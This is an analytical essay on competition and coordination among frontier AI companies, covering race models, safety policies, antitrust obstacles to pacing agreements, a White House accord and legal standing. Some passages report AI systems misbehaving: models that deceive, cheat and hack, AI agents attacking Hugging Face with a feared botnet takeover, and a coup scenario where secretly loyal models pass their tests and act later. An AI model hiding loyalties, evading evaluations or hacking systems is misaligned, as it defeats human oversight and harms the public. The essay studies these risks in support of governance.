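METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks double about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours.

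If two companies improve at this rate and one is six months ahead, its time horizon is about 3.2 times (2^(6/3.6)) as long as its rival's. When the leader's model can do 27-hour tasks half the time, the rival's can do tasks of about 8.5 hours equally often. The ratio stays at 3.2 as long as both keep the same pace.

The factor changes if one company speeds up. If the leader's doubling time is D months and the rival's is F months, the factor is multiplied by 2^(t/D − t/F) after t months. For example, if the leader's doubling time falls to 3.0 months and the rival's stays at 3.6, the factor grows to about 1.6 times its original size in a year, reaching 5.0. The rival would then need more than eight months at its own pace to reach the leader's level at the end of that year.

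| Leader's doubling time | Rival's doubling time | Factor at the start | Factor after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 3.0 months | 3.6 months | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 1.9 months | 3.6 months | 3.2 | 25 |
| 3.6 months | 3.0 months | 3.2 | 2.0 |

The last row shows a rival that improves faster than the leader. Goldstein and Salib argue that followers catch up cheaply, so this is a real possibility.

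The row with a doubling time of 1.9 months is an extreme case, but METR found signs that one leader, Anthropic, is speeding up. Anthropic let METR's researchers examine internal data and interview staff over 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI, largely as an assistant to human researchers.

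A company 1.9 times as fast as a rival that doubles every 3.6 months would double about every 1.9 months. The resulting factor of 25 is only an illustration, because METR compared Anthropic with its own past and used a different measure from time horizon. Other companies are probably speeding up too, which would keep the gap smaller. METR's 95 percent interval for the speed-up runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which would put the factor between 10 and about 200 over a year.

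Amodei warns of a "runaway advantage", in which the leader uses each generation of AI to build the next and becomes hard to catch. He says he fears an authoritarian country will gain this advantage first, but METR's evidence of an early version of this process comes from his own company.

Rivals may also find it hard to tell how far behind they are. The models behind much of Anthropic's speed-up are unreleased, so competitors cannot buy and test them. The nonprofit METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing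 that publishing the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would make the dangers worse. That is a reasonable worry, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and rivals who don't know how large a lead is can't judge when they need to respond.

Time horizon measures capability and only loosely tracks power. One reason is that test tasks are tidier than real ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which models handle much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest. He also finds that from June to October, the length of tasks OpenAI's models complete 80 percent of the time in the company's own work grew much more slowly than influential forecasts implied. His critique uses little data from Anthropic because the company hasn't released comparable figures.

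A longer time horizon matters only if it lets a company do something important that its rival can't. If breaking into a power company's network takes 20 hours of skilled work, a model with a 27-hour horizon has a good chance of succeeding, while one with an 8.5-hour horizon will probably fail. If the job takes three hours, both models will usually succeed, so the leader gains little. Power also depends on chips, money, customers and legal authority. A company with the second-best model could run far more agents than the leader if it had ten times as many chips.

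### Shared owners and suppliers

Many of the rivals depend on the same few firms. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024. Google, which competes with Anthropic, owned about 14 percent of it in early 2025. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI's reorganization in October 2025, and the following month it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Nvidia, which already had a stake in OpenAI, agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic in the same deal.

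Suppose OpenAI discovers a serious abuse at Anthropic, and exposing it would add $10 billion to OpenAI's value and take $15 billion off Anthropic's. An investor with 10 percent of each company would lose a net $500 million if OpenAI exposed the abuse. That investor would prefer OpenAI to keep quiet, although OpenAI's other owners would not.

The investors often can't act on such a preference. Google had no votes and no board seat at Anthropic in 2025. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in 2024 that Google had not gained enough influence over Anthropic to justify a merger investigation. In 2025, it found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI, but not control.

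Cloud contracts may affect competition more than shareholdings do. In a January 2025 report, FTC staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the deals required the AI companies to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services, and gave the cloud companies some consultation rights and access to sensitive technical and business information. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for an AI company to change suppliers.

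Most of the AI industry uses Nvidia's chips. Google designs its own, and Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's chips alongside Nvidia's. But one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all advanced chips, whoever designs them. An interruption in its production would hurt every American AI company at once.

This dependence weakens the balance among AI companies, but it gives the suppliers some power over each of them. If Anthropic started doing something plainly dangerous, Amazon could do more to stop it by shutting down servers than OpenAI could by publishing a critical report. But Amazon would lose a large customer and damage its own investment, so it might wait too long. Governments can also pressure these suppliers, and one government has authority over most of the big American companies. A president who wanted AI companies to help with something illegal wouldn't face independent powers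 as Napoleon did.

### Who would refuse

Commercial rivals have good reasons to embarrass each other, but stopping a company that is close to dominating the rest could be expensive, and the rival that acts bears the expense while the others share the benefit. A weaker company may prefer to sell itself to the leader or become its partner. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The promise was meant to prevent a reckless race, but keeping it would also have strengthened the leader at the point when a balance of power required rivals to oppose it.

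*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research nonprofit Forethought, starts from the fact that anyone trying to seize power illegally has always needed help from people who can refuse, such as soldiers, police and officials. In August 1991, a coup in the Soviet Union collapsed after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building. The report warns that once AI can do these people's work, a leader may not need their consent.

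The paper describes three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey that one person. Someone at an AI company could secretly train models to serve them. Those models could pass their tests, enter military service and act later. Or a few people in a company or government could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use its skill in hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion to build up power until they could take control.

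Competition helps most in the last case, because when several companies have similar models, nobody has exclusive access. It does less to constrain a head of state with an obedient robot army, because the robots would follow orders even if other companies sold better AI. A supplier could decline to build such an army, but that only works if every other capable supplier declines too.

The authors recommend that AI companies write and enforce rules against this kind of misuse, test their models for hidden loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several groups instead of limiting access to a few insiders. They want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

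Buying from several suppliers is the recommendation that relies most on competition, and its value depends on how the government connects the systems. Suppose each of three suppliers independently has a 5 percent chance of delivering a model with a secret loyalty. If an attack order needs approval from all three models, the chance that all three are disloyal is 1 in 8,000. If each model instead runs a third of the army, and a third is enough for a coup, the chance that at least one is disloyal is about 14 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single supplier. The chances would not be independent if the suppliers trained their models on the output of the same flawed model.

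Fear of a coup could also make the problem worse. A commenter on the report's LessWrong post imagined a "cynical world" in which leaders respond by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies. The commenter did not endorse this prediction, but a government could easily present such a takeover as the oversight the report recommends.

### A balance among companies that each have power over people

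Amodei lists AI companies among those who might misuse powerful AI to gain control, although he calls this "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of one. He ranks them fourth, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large datacenters. AI companies have the models, the datacenters, the expertise and daily contact with huge numbers of users. He writes that they mostly lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state", so much of what they would need to do to seize power would be illegal or look very suspicious. But he thinks a company could use its products to brainwash its users.

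He also argues that even if several states have equally strong AI and none can conquer another, each can still repress its own people, who have no powerful AI to defend themselves with. Similarly, OpenAI's strength might stop Google from dominating OpenAI without protecting the people Google's products manipulate. The large companies could keep each other in check even if each one shaped its users' political opinions to suit itself.

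Amodei thinks ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be enough to control AI companies, because it exists mainly to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud. He suggests that companies make voluntary public pledges not to build or stockpile military hardware privately, let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, or use their products to spread propaganda in their own favor.

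In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that AI may soon be so capable that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of it. He wants AI companies to divide power internally more than other firms do, and gives as an example Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. He also cites the British East India Company as a business that took on some of the powers of a state. Its strong commercial rivals included a French company with its own troops in India, but British forces defeated the French there by 1761. The East India Company went on to govern much of the subcontinent. Parliament began regulating it in earnest in 1773 but did not end its rule until 1858.

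## How rivalry creates risk, and agreements among rivals

Companies close enough in ability to check one another are also close enough to race, which gives each a reason to skimp on safety. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," Hassabis said. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), quotes this exchange and asks why slowing down together is so hard if both men want it.

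### A model of the race

Much of the formal work on how rivalry creates risk starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a short paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

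Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, μ, reflects how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. When μ is small, the teams are nearly equal in skill, so a team that drops its precautions can easily take the lead.

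Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the team gains εse/μ. It also loses ε/n from the extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), and if μ is larger than en, every team chooses total safety.

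With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams in this position take every precaution. Five teams choose s = 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster. If the five teams disliked each other half as much (e = 0.5), the chance would be 20 percent.

Knowing more raises the chance of disaster. The table gives that chance, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
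|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to compensate. When every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level s is its lead over the second team divided by e. At e = 1, a team that is 0.2 ahead chooses s = 0.2, and a team that is at least 1 ahead takes no risks.

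Adding teams raises the danger in nearly every version of the model. The exception is a race in which skill matters far more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. In that race only weak teams take risks, and with more teams, the best one is less likely to be weak.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge to reduce the number of competitors. This conflicts with the goal of having several strong AI companies so that none can dominate. A single merged company might well be more careful, but it would have no rivals to expose its wrongdoing, hire its dissenters or sell defenses to the people it harms.

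In the model, one team wins everything, each team chooses its safety level once, and only the winner can cause a disaster. But real AI companies sell competing products for years and keep adjusting to each other.

### Two companies and a fine

A smaller example shows why two companies may race even when both would rather not. They compete for a prize worth 10, and each can be careful or fast. An accident by either company destroys the prize, and each loses a further 10.

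If both companies are careful, there is no accident and each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 5. If only one goes fast, it has an 80 percent chance of winning, but there is a 10 percent risk of an accident. The fast company then expects 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 10 = 6.2, and the careful one expects 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8. If both go fast, the risk of an accident is 20 percent and each expects 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2.

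| What the company expects | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| If it is careful | 5 | 0.8 |
| If it is fast | 6.2 | 2 |

Each company does better by 1.2 if it goes fast, whatever its rival does. So both go fast and expect 2 each, although they could have had 5 each.

Now suppose that a fast company has to pay a liability L after an accident. Against a careful rival, going fast brings 6.2 − 0.1L, which is less than the 5 from being careful once L is above 12. Against a fast rival, it brings 2 − 0.2L, which is less than the 0.8 from being careful once L is above 6. A liability above 12 therefore makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. Between 6 and 12, each company wants to do the opposite of the other, so one may still race. Liability deters a company only if it expects to pay, so if victims would win only half their cases, L would have to be above 24 to have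 the same effect as a certain liability above 12.

Without liability, even the prospect of a very bad accident may not make companies careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model of the race to artificial general intelligence in which companies deploy early however large the shared catastrophe would be. A small change to the example shows how that can happen. Suppose the risk of an accident is 20 percent whenever at least one company goes fast. A company facing a fast rival can then no longer lower the risk by being careful. It expects 2 if it goes fast and −0.4 if it doesn't. Raising the cost of an accident from 10 to 1,000 lowers both figures by the same amount, so going fast still pays more. A liability that only fast companies pay would lower only the first figure.

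Against a careful rival, though, a company in the changed example does better by being careful, because going fast now brings only 4.4. Each company therefore wants to match its rival's choice. Fudenberg and Koh study this situation in *Racing to Ruin*. Their two firms develop a technology until they choose to stop for good, and when the risk is high compared with the profit from going further, each prefers to stop only if its rival does too. If each firm immediately sees what the other does, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops knows that its rival will notice and stop as well. If the firms learn of each other's actions slowly enough, they may never stop, which makes disaster certain.

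This seems to contradict the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information is dangerous. But in their model, teams make one choice and cannot respond to each other, so a team learns only how close the race is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to a rival's restraint with their own. Even then, more transparency can do harm, because a firm that is unsure whether its rival is rational may use better information to wait until the rival has stopped first.

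In September, the same economists added safety research to their analysis in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In their model, research makes AI safer at a steady rate, and the danger depends on how far the best AI model is ahead of that research. When the danger is low, the firms only race. When it is high, they predict that the leader will wait for safety research to catch up, even if no government forces it to. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can persist. Waiting is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest AI models, as AI companies including Anthropic do, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival finds out.

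In both papers, the firms fear the disaster because it would end their own profits. A company has much less reason to hold back if the harm falls mainly on people outside it.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Anthropic's safety policy changed as the models would predict. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause training more capable AI models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped this unilateral commitment. Under the new version, it would delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that such commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Companies rarely give such direct evidence of their motives, although Anthropic has an interest in blaming its rivals for a decision that lets it sell more.

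Other companies' rules already took rivals' conduct into account. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry that would protect society only if all relevant developers offered similar protection.

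Each of these clauses is reasonable for the company that wrote it, because once a rival has released a model that helps people make weapons, a second such model may add little danger. Together, though, the clauses let the least careful developer loosen every company's rules.

In July 2026, senior staff at several leading AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

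### A race to the top

Amodei has long argued that competition can also improve safety. He thinks that if one company shows that careful practices are compatible with commercial success, others will copy them, which he calls a "race to the top". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's main evidence in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

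This is plausible, since AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, but it is one executive's account of his own recruiting. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise the practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of how much it matters. He also objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front in capabilities for its example to influence others, and so pushes everyone else to go faster too.

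Safety frameworks are a better test because their dates are public. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. This order fits Amodei's story, but governments were also pressing companies to publish. Britain asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks. It is therefore hard to tell how much Anthropic's example influenced the later companies.

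According to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), Anthropic invited outside evaluators to work inside the company in September 2026, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement within a day. No law required either company to do this. However, hosting evaluators does not slow a company down the way a pause would. No other company matched Anthropic's earlier promise to pause in the same unconditional form, and Anthropic itself gave it up.

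### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

The invitation to evaluators was part of a larger plan. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had advanced much faster since the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

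Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can now study these behaviors, and he argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

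He set out three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order:

- Embedded evaluators. Each company gives outside experts, such as staff from METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
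- Coordination among companies in democratic countries, which would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Global coordination, in which democratic governments also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes an essay's four levels of global coordination, rising from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. It also raises the problem of checking compliance. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. The use of AI to improve AI is also hard to detect, because a data center training a new model looks from the outside like one answering users' questions.

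Amodei proposes embedded evaluators to address this problem. They could see the hidden models that, in Fudenberg and Koh's work, make restraint hard to sustain, and could confirm to one company that another had slowed down. This works only at companies that let them in, and Chinese companies are not expected to do so soon.

### The antitrust problem

The plan for companies to agree on limits faces an antitrust problem, which Amodei acknowledged in a footnote mentioning government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually judge these under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, regardless of effects or motives, including price-fixing and bare agreements among competitors to produce less.

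Holland & Knight, an American law firm, warns that a court could see a pacing agreement among AI companies as a limit on output. Such an agreement might limit the computing power used for training, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. The firm suggests that companies that promise to slow down together are in a much worse legal position than companies that fund joint safety research and each set their own schedule.

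The Supreme Court has rejected a safety argument for less competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had forbidden its members to compete on price for a project, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Court held that the society could not defend its rule by assuming that competition itself was unreasonable. AI companies could try to distinguish their case by arguing that a joint standard makes for a better product, an argument courts often accept. That argument fits a shared test of models' hacking ability better than a shared limit on the pace of development.

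The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives competitors who work together some antitrust protection, which Holland & Knight calls partial. Courts must judge joint research ventures and standard-setting organizations under the rule of reason instead of treating their conduct as illegal per se. If they notify the government, a successful plaintiff can collect only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. A joint laboratory studying how to control AI agents could qualify. But the statute generally excludes agreements that restrict members' own separate research, which a pacing agreement would have to do.

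Amodei wrote that the government would not have to join the companies' discussions but would need to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", CBS News reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. A promise by officials not to prosecute would not be enough, because private plaintiffs can enforce the Sherman Act too.

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis had publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he published them, and the plaintiffs argue that this amounted to an illegal agreement that makes their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, but they argue that competitors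 may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

The 1978 case supports the plaintiffs, but they still have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Three rival executives' praise for Amodei's essay suggests only that they wanted one. Anthropic and OpenAI also kept releasing frontier models that autumn, which makes it harder to argue that subscribers got less. Even so, the threat of a long case and triple damages gives lawyers good reason to keep their companies out of talks about slowing down together. Customers who want faster products can sue over a joint slowdown, while people whom a reckless release might injure have no comparable way to demand one.

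### Slowing down alone

David Sacks, the investor who told the two leading companies to slow down by themselves, thought the legal problem was an excuse. In a post that appears in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI "are the frontier" and had claimed that their lead was growing. He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law to "form a cartel".

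Sacks is right that the law allows a company to slow down by itself, but whether this is practical depends on the company's lead. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a company far ahead of everyone can take every precaution. But Sacks described two leaders, and if they are close together, they are in the position of the two companies in the example, where the careful one gives up 1.2 whatever its rival does. Sacks also suggested that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", but Section 1 covers agreements between competitors.

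His remark that the companies already face enormous product liability is a better argument. If they expected to pay more than 12 in the example, each would slow down without any agreement, and they would have little need for a waiver.

The companies have slowed down somewhat on their own. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, slowed its wider development work and temporarily stopped work on its next model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, as Diario TI reported in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei called these measures experiments, not permanent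 commitments.

A six-week delay is modest. If capabilities double every 3.6 months and the delay set back all of Anthropic's progress by six weeks, its models' time horizons would be about 23% shorter than without the delay. A delay of that length would matter to a company with a rival close behind it, but it would remove less than a quarter of a six-month lead.

Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter (2026), which cites Reuters. Anthropic's voluntary wait is thus roughly a sixth to a quarter of what it would accept if its rivals had to do the same, much as the race models predict. Still, it did adopt a wait without being required to, so Sacks was partly right.

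### The cartel charge

Others suspected that Anthropic wanted more than safety. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that new rules would protect established companies from newcomers that could not afford to comply. A Townhall article argues that an audit burdens a startup more than a large company because it costs both about the same, while liability grows with the harm a product does. The article also puts Meta's open models only about four months behind the best closed ones and predicts that the gap will close unless Washington preserves it.

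Critics on the left make a similar objection. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and was about to sell shares to the public. He concludes that the industry should not police itself. Sacks wants the companies to act alone and leave the law as it is, whereas Karpf wants public rules that the companies do not write.

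A safety agreement can raise companies' profits, as a cartel can. In the example, two companies that agree to be careful earn 10 between them instead of 4, so profiting from an agreement proves little about their motives. It matters more whether the agreement makes people outside the companies safer and whether weaker rivals can still catch up. A cap on how fast every company may improve would keep the companies in their current order, while a rule that applies only above a dangerous level of capability would let weaker rivals keep advancing until they reached that level.

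Amodei's November proposals are closer to the second kind. He wants a law, covering only frontier companies, that would let a qualified agency block models that pass certain thresholds without matching safety improvements. He also says the law should not shield companies from civil liability, which answers Townhall's complaint that his first essay didn't mention liability. The law would avoid most of the antitrust problem because companies would be following a statute rather than an agreement with each other. They can jointly ask Congress for it, because courts do not treat joint lobbying as an antitrust violation.

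The evaluators are a weaker point in his plan. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative links it to Anthropic through a funder, Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. A firm that would lose about $200 million a year by offending its client lacks the independence Madison wanted, even if its staff are honest.

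### The White House accord

The Trump administration chose a voluntary approach. On September 29, 2026, the president and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company agreed to four steps:

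1. Set up internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep them from hacking other systems.
2. Give an internal team the job of making sure that the controls work.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them.
4. Have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

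The steps are sensible and resemble how banks manage risk, but none of them limits how fast a company develops its models. When asked whether the accord was binding, Trump said, "I think it's morally binding," CBS News reported in *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. The accord has no penalties, and NDTV Profit pointed out that it leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply. The findings go to a committee of the company's own board. Someone who suspects that a company has ignored its auditor has no right under the accord to see the report.

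The signers also promised to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns. The administration did not offer the waiver Amodei had asked for.

The companies and the administration's AI task force met on December 3 and agreed on deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and "will aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). No deadline applies to the auditors' work itself, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

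Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, was one of the officials at the meeting. His presence makes the FTC less likely to sue the companies over those dates, but it would not stop a subscriber from suing. It also does not give the FTC any power to enforce the accord. A company could hire its auditor on December 31, replace it in February for finding too much, and still have met every deadline.

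## Who can take an AI company to court

Anyone with a grievance against one of the six signatories of the White House accord can file a lawsuit, although nobody outside the six can enforce the accord itself. Before a judge considers whether the company did anything wrong, the claimant has to show that the court can hear her case. In any court she needs a cause of action and must sue before a deadline, and in a US federal court she also needs standing. If she accepted terms that send disputes to private arbitration, a judge may never hear her case.

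### The federal standing test

The usual test comes from *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The claimant must have a concrete injury of her own that has happened or is imminent. The injury must be fairly traceable to the defendant's conduct, and a ruling in her favor must be likely to redress it. In that case, environmentalists challenged a government rule that exempted American projects abroad from checks meant to protect endangered species. Two of them had traveled to Egypt and Sri Lanka to see threatened animals. The Supreme Court held that their hope of returning "some day", without any actual plans, did not show an imminent injury.

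In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a 2008 law that let the government intercept foreigners' communications without individual warrants. They expected it to record their calls with clients and sources abroad, and some had begun flying out to talk in person. The Court ruled five to four that they lacked standing because the harm they feared was not "certainly impending". The majority listed five things that would all have to happen for the harm to occur: the government would target their contacts, choose this law to do it, get a judge's approval, succeed in the interception, and catch the challengers' own conversations. If each had an independent 70 percent chance, the chance of all five would be 17 percent. The Court also disregarded the cost of the flights, because otherwise people could create standing by spending money to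 avoid a harm they feared. It acknowledged in a footnote that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm.

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Court let 1,853 of them claim damages because the bureau had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because their false alerts had stayed in the bureau's files and the risk of harm had not materialized. Five justices agreed that people facing an imminent and substantial risk of harm can seek a court order to prevent it, but that the risk alone does not entitle them to seek damages.

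Vandevelde, Samplin and colleagues (2026), in *The Article III Standing Problem for AI Scraping Anti Circumvention Claims*, explain that showing a company broke a statute is no longer enough to sue it in federal court. An intangible injury counts only if it closely resembles a harm that courts have traditionally recognized. Writers who sued Meta over AI training met this test. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, that removing copyright information from their work interfered with a property right.

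Ana's brother, whose drinking she discussed with a chatbot, would probably have standing too if the company sold what she had typed about him, because the TransUnion majority named disclosure of private information as a traditional harm. If the company had only compiled a profile of him, he would be more like the 6,332 class members who lacked standing because TransUnion had not given their credit files to third parties.

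State courts set their own rules on standing, which are often looser than the federal rules, and many of the suits against AI companies are in California's courts.

### Four claimants

Parents whose child died after long conversations with a chatbot have an obvious injury, and damages count as redress, so the company will mostly contest causation. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in October 2026. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT steered him from Marcus Aurelius toward nihilism over three months. They also allege that he asked it directly about ending his life at about 2:10 a.m. on March 30, that it alerted nobody, and that he died 23 days later. OpenAI can argue that other things drove him to suicide. But there is a minute-by-minute record of how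 he used ChatGPT, which most cases about dangerous products lack.

A citizen who fears a catastrophe is in a much worse position. Suppose she can prove that a company's next model gives every American a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in an AI disaster. Across 340 million people, that is 34,000 expected deaths. But her own death is very unlikely and everyone else shares the danger, so a federal court would probably dismiss her case, even if it would hear one from the parents of a child who had died.

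Survivors of an AI disaster would have standing to sue, but they might recover little. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits filed in November, cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

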